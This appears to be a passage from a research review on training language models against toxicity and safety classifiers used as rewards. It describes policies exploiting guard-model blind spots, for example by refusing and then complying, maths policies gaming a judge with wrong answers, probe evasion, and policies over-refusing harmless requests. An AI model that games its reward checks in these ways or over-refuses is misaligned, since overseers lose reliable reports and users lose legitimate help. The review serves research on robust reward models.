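When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open guard model, the result depended on the grader. Measured by Qwen3Guard, the amount of harm that WildGuard confidently passed stayed near 0.2% in both runs. Measured by gpt-oss, it rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%).

Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Of 310 such responses late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how much a response helps with a harmful request, gave the original Llama 0.018 and the trained policies 0.046 and 0.031, which fits gpt-oss's results better than Qwen3Guard's. No person checked these responses, so gpt-oss may overstate the rise.

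The policy may have been exploiting a gap in WildGuard's training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited that data in *When Refusal Looks Safe* and found that none of its 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts was labelled harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes another guard model, also lists responses that refuse and then comply among that model's typical errors.

Even in the run with the significant rise, the policy became safer overall. Dividing the amount by the share gives the total harmful responses by gpt-oss's grading, which fell from about 10% to 3%. WildGuard confidently passed only a tenth of the harmful responses early on but two thirds later. A developer monitoring this run with WildGuard would have seen harm almost disappear, and one using Qwen3Guard would have seen much the same.

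Lee and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the share and the amount with two graders. Their procedure for approving a judge has four stages. Developers first fix the wording of the question and the confidence threshold, then test the judge on responses that people have labelled. In the third stage, they train a policy and track the amount of confidently passed harm. The judge passes if that amount falls significantly, but developers change the judge or the form of the reward if it rises significantly. Any other result leads to the fourth stage, a human audit. A significant rise by the second grader's count also triggers the audit, as it would have for WildGuard.

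The offline tests and the training test have to be repeated if the judge's developer releases a new version. Jev changed versions during the study, and rescoring 4,324 test items cost 14 cents. The new version made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, so the update had not removed the weakness. Only the rule for choosing the threshold was fixed in advance. The researchers drew the other criteria from the same runs they report, so nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on a new case.

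### What people found

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 8 of these 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5% to 23%). The amounts in the table are based on Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label. Of the 60 responses, 18 had that label, and the final human label was "harmful" for 2 of them, so the absolute amounts are probably several times too high.

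The two annotators often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.21. Of the 60 responses, 33.3% were called harmful by at least one annotator, but the two never both called the same confident miss harmful. Most of what the graders counted as missed harm is in responses that people are also unsure about. Other guard models have the same problem. *HaloGuard 2.0* reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of its own model and attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to differences in policy.

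The audit also found harm that Qwen3Guard's counts leave out. Of 98 responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe, people called 2 harmful. After reweighting, that is about 0.1% of all such responses, which make up nearly the whole output. In the same two runs, Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe about 1% of the late responses that Jev passed, and people confirmed roughly one in nine of those, which also gives about 0.1%. Harm that both models miss may therefore be as common as the confirmed harm that Qwen3Guard catches. Each estimate depends on two responses, so either could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

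The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't show whether harm by human standards rose or fell among the responses that Jev passed. The downward trends in the table are still informative if the graders overstate harm by the same factor throughout training, but if that factor changed as the policy changed, the trends could be wrong too.

### Different judges miss the same responses

Safety judges share many errors, which limits how many of one judge's misses a second can catch. On WildGuardTest, a set of responses with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Lee and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, so that all three judges would refer the same proportion of responses to a stronger judge. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard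 33. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been unrelated to Jev's, about 3 of its misses would have been among Jev's 30. In fact, 15 were, as were 16 of WildGuard's.

Stronger models did little better on the harm that people found in the audit. People had labelled 10 of the confidently passed responses harmful. The language model gpt-4o-mini flagged none of them, and the much newer gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 both flagged the same single response. This may be weaker evidence of a shared weakness among the judges than it looks, since the annotators agreed on none of the 10. The overlap on WildGuardTest is better evidence.

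Different models also tend to make the same errors on other tasks. Rao (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev and a similar open model with inexpensive language models that grade answers against a list of criteria. On the errors that Jev and the open model made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and that more accurate models do this more often. The most accurate grader available may therefore not make independent errors.

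Raising Jev's threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 reduced the share of harmful WildGuardTest responses it confidently passed from 11.2% to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses then needed a second judge.

### Refusals and helpfulness

The policies trained on Jev's probability became safer but gave worse answers. On ordinary instructions, a language model comparing answers preferred those of the trained Llama policies to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. Their answers averaged 183 and 283 tokens, down from 444. The trained Qwen policies refused 48% and 77% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 18% before training. The trained Llama policies refused slightly fewer of these requests than before.

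Adding Jev's helpfulness rating to the reward on borderline and harmless prompts restored most of the lost answer quality. The two Llama policies then won 59% and 53% of comparisons with the original model, and they gave harmful answers to at most 3.3% of HarmBench requests. The Qwen policies still lost slightly more often than they won. Some policies also still refused many harmless requests, including one of the two Qwen policies, which refused 70%.

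The Qwen team ran into the refusal problem when it used a guard model as a reward. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team gave the language model Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The team then graded the policy with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid grading it with its own reward model. Without the reasoning mode, the results were as follows, in percent.

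| Policy | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| Guard model only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Guard model plus helpfulness | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

With the guard model alone, the policy refused nearly everything. Many of these refusals were appropriate, since 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful, but nothing in the training rewarded the policy for answering. The reward in the last row combined a helpfulness score with penalties for unsafe responses and smaller penalties for refusals. The policy trained on that reward rarely refused, even though most of the prompts were harmful.

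The last row also suggests that training concentrates the remaining harm in what the classifier misses. The share of responses flagged as unsafe fell from 52.5% to 13.5% with Qwen3-235B as the grader, and from 35.3% to 1.9% with WildGuard. The difference shrank from 17 points to 12, but by the end WildGuard flagged only about a seventh as many responses as the larger model. The two models may just have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. But when a request is harmful, a reward that discourages refusals favours responses that are neither refusals nor flagged as unsafe, and a guard model's misses do the most damage among those responses. The useless policy avoided this problem by refusing almost everything, which is why the two graders' labels for it match almost perfectly.

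In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues used WildGuard as the reward in a game. One language model plays both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get harmful answers, and a defender, which responds to them. The defender is rewarded when WildGuard labels its response harmless and when it answers harmless requests instead of refusing them. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 18% of the disguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest, down from 30%, and it answered about as many harmless requests as before.

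They argue that the gains don't just reflect WildGuard's errors. When they trained with Qwen3Guard instead, most safety scores were even better. Other graders also recorded improvement. With one automated attack method, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 31% to 19%, as measured by HarmBench's classifier. This is good evidence that total harm fell. It is weaker evidence about missed harm, because none of these comparisons counts the harmful responses that WildGuard passes, and Lee and colleagues' figures suggest that other guard models would overlook many of the same ones.

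The attacker's reward for harmful responses doesn't help find these misses, because it depends on WildGuard's label. If a response contains harm that WildGuard can't recognise, the attacker loses that part of the reward and the defender gains it. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at the game's equilibrium responds safely to every possible request, but their proof also defines "safely" according to the reward model.

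### A more accurate judge, a shallower exploit

Training has also produced many wrong answers that the reward model missed, on a task where the correct behaviour was harder to learn. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The reward was a judge's calibrated probability that the answer was correct, and the judge didn't see the right answer. In one of the 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to new problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing improved accuracy by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5 points, so the judge limited improvement for at least that policy.

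Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in a judge's acceptance of wrong answers, divided by the largest rise possible. Judges with higher AUCs before training were exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The real uncertainty is larger because some pairings shared a judge or a policy. AUC also leaves a lot unexplained. With the smaller policy, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83, but their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 37%, 67% and 85% of the possible increase.

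The contrast with Jev probably arises because the policies had different ways to raise their reward. A chat model can refuse a harmful request without learning anything new, and a refusal is harmless and highly rewarded. A small model can't start solving maths problems as easily, so it can raise its reward more easily by writing wrong answers that look right. Wang also used no KL penalty, although Lee and colleagues' penalty was very weak.

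Learning to avoid toxicity looks more like learning to refuse than learning maths, since almost any language model can write bland text. But Lee and colleagues mainly measured whether responses helped to cause harm, so their results may not carry over to toxic language. They trained only small adapters on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with two runs per condition. Nearly all the evidence that missed harm shrinks during training comes from one commercial judge, which apparently still scored much of the harm it missed slightly worse than a refusal. An older toxicity classifier may instead score polite insults better than ordinary sentences, as in the earlier worked example. Wen and co-authors showed in 2023 that language models can learn to write implicitly toxic text that toxicity classifiers miss.

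## What narrows the gap between the classifier's training data and the policy's outputs?

The most direct remedy is to have people label the policy's own outputs and retrain the classifier on those labels. It also has the best supporting evidence, though most of this comes from chat and summarisation, not toxicity. Cheaper remedies constrain the policy or try to make better use of existing labels and classifiers.

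### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but neither changes the classifier's scores. In the earlier worked example, no value of $\beta$ brings true toxicity below about 1.4%, because veiled toxic text earns slightly more reward than benign text. If the classifier scored veiled text 0.95, as it does open abuse, toxicity at the same $\beta$ would be under 0.1%.

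Limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point can still prevent the worst outcomes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small chat policy against even smaller reward models and treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. In the first round of training, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. Stopping earlier would have avoided this, but a developer needs human ratings or a gold model to know when to stop, because the training reward can keep rising while the true score falls.

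A KL penalty can also be too weak to matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a weight of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two answers predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected the penalty might be unnecessary.

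### Labelling what the policy writes

For a toxicity classifier, retraining in rounds would work like this:

1. Train a policy against the current classifier.
2. Sample outputs from the policy, including low-scoring ones, and have people label them.
3. Add the labels to the existing data and retrain the classifier.
4. Train a new policy from the reference model against the new classifier, and repeat.

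A policy that exploits its classifier makes the classifier's misses easier to find. In the worked example, 1,000 outputs from the reference model contain about 10 veiled toxic texts, while 1,000 from the policy trained at $\beta=0.02$ contain 76. At $\beta=0.1$ there are only 16, so labelling the trained policy's outputs has little advantage over labelling the reference model's when exploitation is mild. Even if the new classifier only raises the score of veiled text from 0.01 to 0.5, such text falls to about 0.01% of the output at $\beta=0.1$.

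False alarms become harder to find because the policy stops writing the harmless texts that the classifier wrongly penalises. To correct both false alarms and missed toxicity, people need to label outputs from the reference model as well as from the policy.

Bai and colleagues called their version of this process iterated online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training examples in that range. They let crowdworkers talk to the best policies so far, collected comparisons of the answers, and trained new reward models and policies on the old and new data together. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so they used several versions of the policy at once.

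To check that the benefit didn't just come from having more data, they trained two policies on about the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used about 15,000 from that dataset, 15,000 from a model whose answers a reward model had selected, and 15,000 from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Both policies were trained only for helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that the method reduces harm.

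Their harmlessness data had a different problem because crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two answers. This taught the reward models what to avoid but not what a good answer to a sensitive question looks like. Early policies learned to repeat exaggerated replies, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A toxicity dataset of mostly clear abuse has the same gap, because it has few examples that could teach a classifier to rank the texts it already considers harmless.

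Wolf and colleagues tested the design choices over four rounds, using a gold reward model instead of people to provide the labels. Retraining helped even when the amount of training data stayed constant, but pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was most reliable, because policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor rarely recovered. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

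### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with the help of web searches, came closer to a test on toxicity. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, including bans on threats, insults and stereotypes. Raters tried to get the chatbot to break one rule at a time and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained a *rule model* on these dialogues to predict the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, and used its predictions as part of the reward. They then collected more dialogues with the improved policy and retrained the models.

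Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. But training did not help with the rules against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, which are among those closest to toxicity, or with the rules on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data for these rules to protect the raters' well-being. They also suggest other causes, such as web searches that returned stereotyped opinions. The result fits a practical difficulty with retraining on toxic outputs, where the labels a classifier needs most are also the most unpleasant to collect.

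Asking raters about specific rules makes scarce labels more useful. Raters judging the same dialogues agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than on whether it had been harmful in general (0.37). A rule model trained on fewer than 400 dialogues reached an AUC of 0.85 at detecting any violation, compared with 0.77 for a general classifier trained on the same data. With half the data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. A developer could likewise ask separate questions about insults, threats and demeaning claims about groups instead of asking whether a text is "toxic".

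Labels on individual dialogues can't correct patterns that appear only across many dialogues. In a test with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, Sparrow's average bias towards stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

### Replacing the human labellers

Recent projects often have a model label the policy's new outputs. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a preference model built from public datasets because open-source developers can rarely afford human feedback during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods in which a language model labels the policy's latest samples, and others in which the policy judges its own. It warns that if the policy and the judge adapt to each other, they may settle on a form of reward exploitation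 that is harder to detect. It also cites evidence that rewards the model generates for itself often fail without human preference data.

For toxicity, a guard model could cheaply label the policy's outputs in each round. Retraining on these labels would expose the classifier to the kind of text the policy produces, but would also teach it to miss toxic outputs that the guard model missed. Human review is therefore most useful for outputs that both models label non-toxic.

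### Examples written to fool a classifier

Developers can pay people to look for a classifier's errors before optimising a policy against it. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa classifier on about 469,000 texts from 11 public datasets of hate and toxicity. Twenty trained annotators then wrote hateful and harmless texts that they hoped it would misclassify. After each of four rounds, the researchers added that round's roughly 10,000 texts to the training data and retrained the classifier.

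From the second round on, half the entries were made by slightly editing another entry so that its label reversed, for example by changing the target of an insult from black people to the local council. In the last two rounds, the annotators based their entries on real hateful content. The table shows the classifier's error rate in percent. *Animosity* means implicit or subtle abuse of a group.

| Round | All entries | Harmless entries | Hateful entries | Animosity |
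|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 49.2 | not recorded |
| 2 | 34.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 44.5 |

After the second round, false alarms became rarer, but the classifier kept missing about a third of the hateful entries and around half of the subtle ones. The entries also got harder, and the classifier did improve on a fixed test set from the last round. Macro-F1 on that set rose from 61 for the classifier that annotators faced in round 2 to 75 for the one in round 3 and 76 for the one in round 4.

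Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. Perspective scored 77% overall and only 48% on the harmless sentences. The comparison somewhat favours the new classifier, because in round 2 the researchers had directed annotators to the same kinds of weakness that HateCheck tests.

Hugging Face used a classifier from this project as the reward in its detoxification tutorial, as did Hu and colleagues in their experiment. The classifier's name, "roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r4-target", indicates that it is the version the annotators attacked in round 4. Neither experiment trained a second policy with the classifier from before the adversarial rounds as the reward, so we can't tell whether the adversarial data made the classifier a better reward.

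### Would a policy find the same errors?

Vidgen and colleagues' annotators tried to write hateful text that the classifier would call harmless, whereas training rewards a policy for any text with a low toxicity score, and most such text really is harmless. The annotators also succeeded whenever a hateful text scored below the classifier's cut-off, even if it still scored above ordinary harmless text. Training would already make that kind of hateful text rarer, so adversarial data helps most if it includes hateful text that scores below ordinary text.

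A reward model can be weak on human-written text even if it works on text from language models. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on model-written answers. The models gave a much higher score to a subtly inaccurate answer written by the researchers than to an honest but unhelpful one. The shift is reversed for comment classifiers, which are trained on human-written text and then score model outputs. Training on adversarial comments doesn't remove this shift, because people wrote those too.

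Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to do the attacking. If $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ another reward model, the attacker's reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R_1(y)-\lambda R_2(y)$$

with $\lambda$ usually above 1. It applies only if $R_1$ rates the answer above the starting model's average for that prompt, and any other answer gets a lower reward. The attacker therefore looks for answers that $R_1$ likes and $R_2$ doesn't.

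The attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the answers it found had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle, quite unlike the fluent hostility that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote. A policy trained to reduce toxicity probably produces text somewhere between these two kinds. The KL penalty discourages random text, because the reference model rarely writes it, but the reward doesn't encourage subtle hatred either. In a simulated test, an ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced a successful attack on only 8% of new prompts, compared with 100% for the attacker.

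Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and ordinary policies could train for three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward.

The method would need to be changed for toxicity. Suppose both models in the formula are toxicity classifiers with a reward of $1-T(y)$, and $\lambda=2$. An insult that the target scores 0.01 and the other classifier scores 0.9 earns the attacker 0.79. If both score it 0.01, it earns −0.99, slightly less than the −0.95 for harmless text that both score 0.05. The attacker is therefore not rewarded for finding insults that both classifiers miss. A harmless sentence that only the other classifier flags also earns 0.79, so people would have to check the labels, because labelling every successful attack as toxic would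 train the target to repeat the other classifier's false positives.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues adapt the reward model to the changing policy without collecting any new labels. Let $\pi_1$ be the model that wrote the labelled texts, $\pi_i$ the current policy and $\ell(y)$ the reward model's loss on a text. What matters is the average loss on the current policy's text, which one can rewrite as an average over the old text:

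$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}[\ell(y)]=\sum_y \pi_i(y)\,\ell(y)=\sum_y \pi_1(y)\,\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\,\ell(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1}\big[w(y)\,\ell(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_1(y)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the *importance weight*. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original model to write a text, that text counts three times as much in retraining the reward model. For a comparison of two answers, the weight is the product of the two answers' ratios.

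One study alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model with new weights. At each change, it also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. In a summarisation task, a gold reward model preferred a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 74% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the rate rose from 65% to 80%. On a chat task, the gains were only about 3 to 4 points.

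The weights may explain little of this gain. Ratios multiply over tokens, so a policy that makes each of 50 tokens 1.1 times as likely gives the text a weight of 117, and a few texts can dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 117 into 1.005 and a million into 1.014, so the reward model trained on almost equally weighted data. Most of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

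As described earlier, moving the reference has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, so it could do harm if the toxicity classifier still has its old errors.

Importance weighting also requires $\pi_1(y)$, the probability of each training text under the model that generated it. Ackermann and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation. The weights can't be calculated directly for a classifier trained on human comments, because thousands of people wrote the comments and there is no generating model from which to compute $\pi_1(y)$.

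Another way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier on equal numbers of comments and policy outputs. If it gives a text a probability $d$ of being a policy output, the weight is $d/(1-d)$. But comments and policy outputs are easy to tell apart. Suppose that 99,900 of 100,000 comments get $d=0.001$ and the other 100 get $d=0.999$. Those 100 comments then have 99.9% of the total weight, so the reward model trains almost entirely on them. If none of them is a veiled insult of the kind the policy writes, reweighting can't teach the reward model to recognise one.

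### Combining several classifiers

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several classifiers into one reward. Suppose three classifiers give a veiled insult toxicity scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.6. The average, 0.21, makes the insult less rewarding than benign text scoring 0.05. Using the highest score would penalise the insult much more, but it would also combine the false alarms of all three classifiers. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts independently of the others, the combination flags 14%.

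Neither rule helps when all the classifiers miss an insult, and Lee and colleagues found in their comparison of judges that safety classifiers miss many of the same examples.

Experiments on chat found modest benefits from using several reward models. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, using either the average or the lowest reward worked nearly as well as pooling all the labels. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether two reward models disagree more on bad answers. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary outputs, but −0.70 on adversarial ones. Penalising disagreement would therefore mostly add noise early in training and become useful only once the policy writes unusual text.

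### Reading the reward from the model's activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. A model might represent hostility internally even when its words are polite, and a probe could in principle detect that. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested probes as a training signal on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 of the model's own responses to toxic comments. Its input was the activations from one layer, averaged over the tokens of a response.

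The model was trained with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, rather than with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. Either the probe or Unitary's RoBERTa toxicity classifier then chose the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The model's toxicity rate on 100 new comments fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with the RoBERTa classifier, 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with the average of ten probes.

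The three results differ by at most four responses in 100, from a single training run. The RoBERTa classifier also graded the outputs, which favours the model trained on its choices. More importantly, it had labelled the probes' training data. Training the probes on the model's own outputs removes the shift from comments to machine-written text, but the labels still came from a comment classifier. If RoBERTa labelled a veiled insult harmless, the probe was trained to do the same. Since a probe needs only 500 examples, people could label them instead.

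Training against a probe might also teach a model to hide toxicity from it. Wehner and Fritz checked this with probes they had kept out of training. These probes detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.94 after training against one probe and 0.99 after training against ten, compared with 0.87 after training against the text classifier. The model didn't seem to have learned to evade the probes, but it trained only on responses it had written beforehand, so it had less opportunity to find their errors than a policy rewarded for fresh samples. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade simple probes during reinforcement learning, but not more elaborate ones.

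### Which remedies have evidence on toxicity?

| Remedy | Toxicity or hate speech | Summarisation or chat |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Faal and colleagues and *Quark* tested its effect on fluency | Ackermann and colleagues varied its strength |
| Retraining on policy outputs | Only as part of Sparrow's broader rules | Bai and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues |
| Adversarial examples | Vidgen and colleagues measured classifier accuracy, not the effect on a policy | Bukharin and colleagues |
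| Importance weighting | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Ensembles | Ten probes in Wehner and Fritz's experiment | Wolf and colleagues |
| Probes | Wehner and Fritz | None |

Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh labels helped with summaries but made no clear difference on simple style tasks, so the benefits of retraining may not carry over to toxicity. A direct test would train one policy against a toxicity classifier trained on comments, and another against the same classifier after retraining it on human labels for the first policy's outputs. People would then count the toxic texts among each policy's low-scoring outputs.
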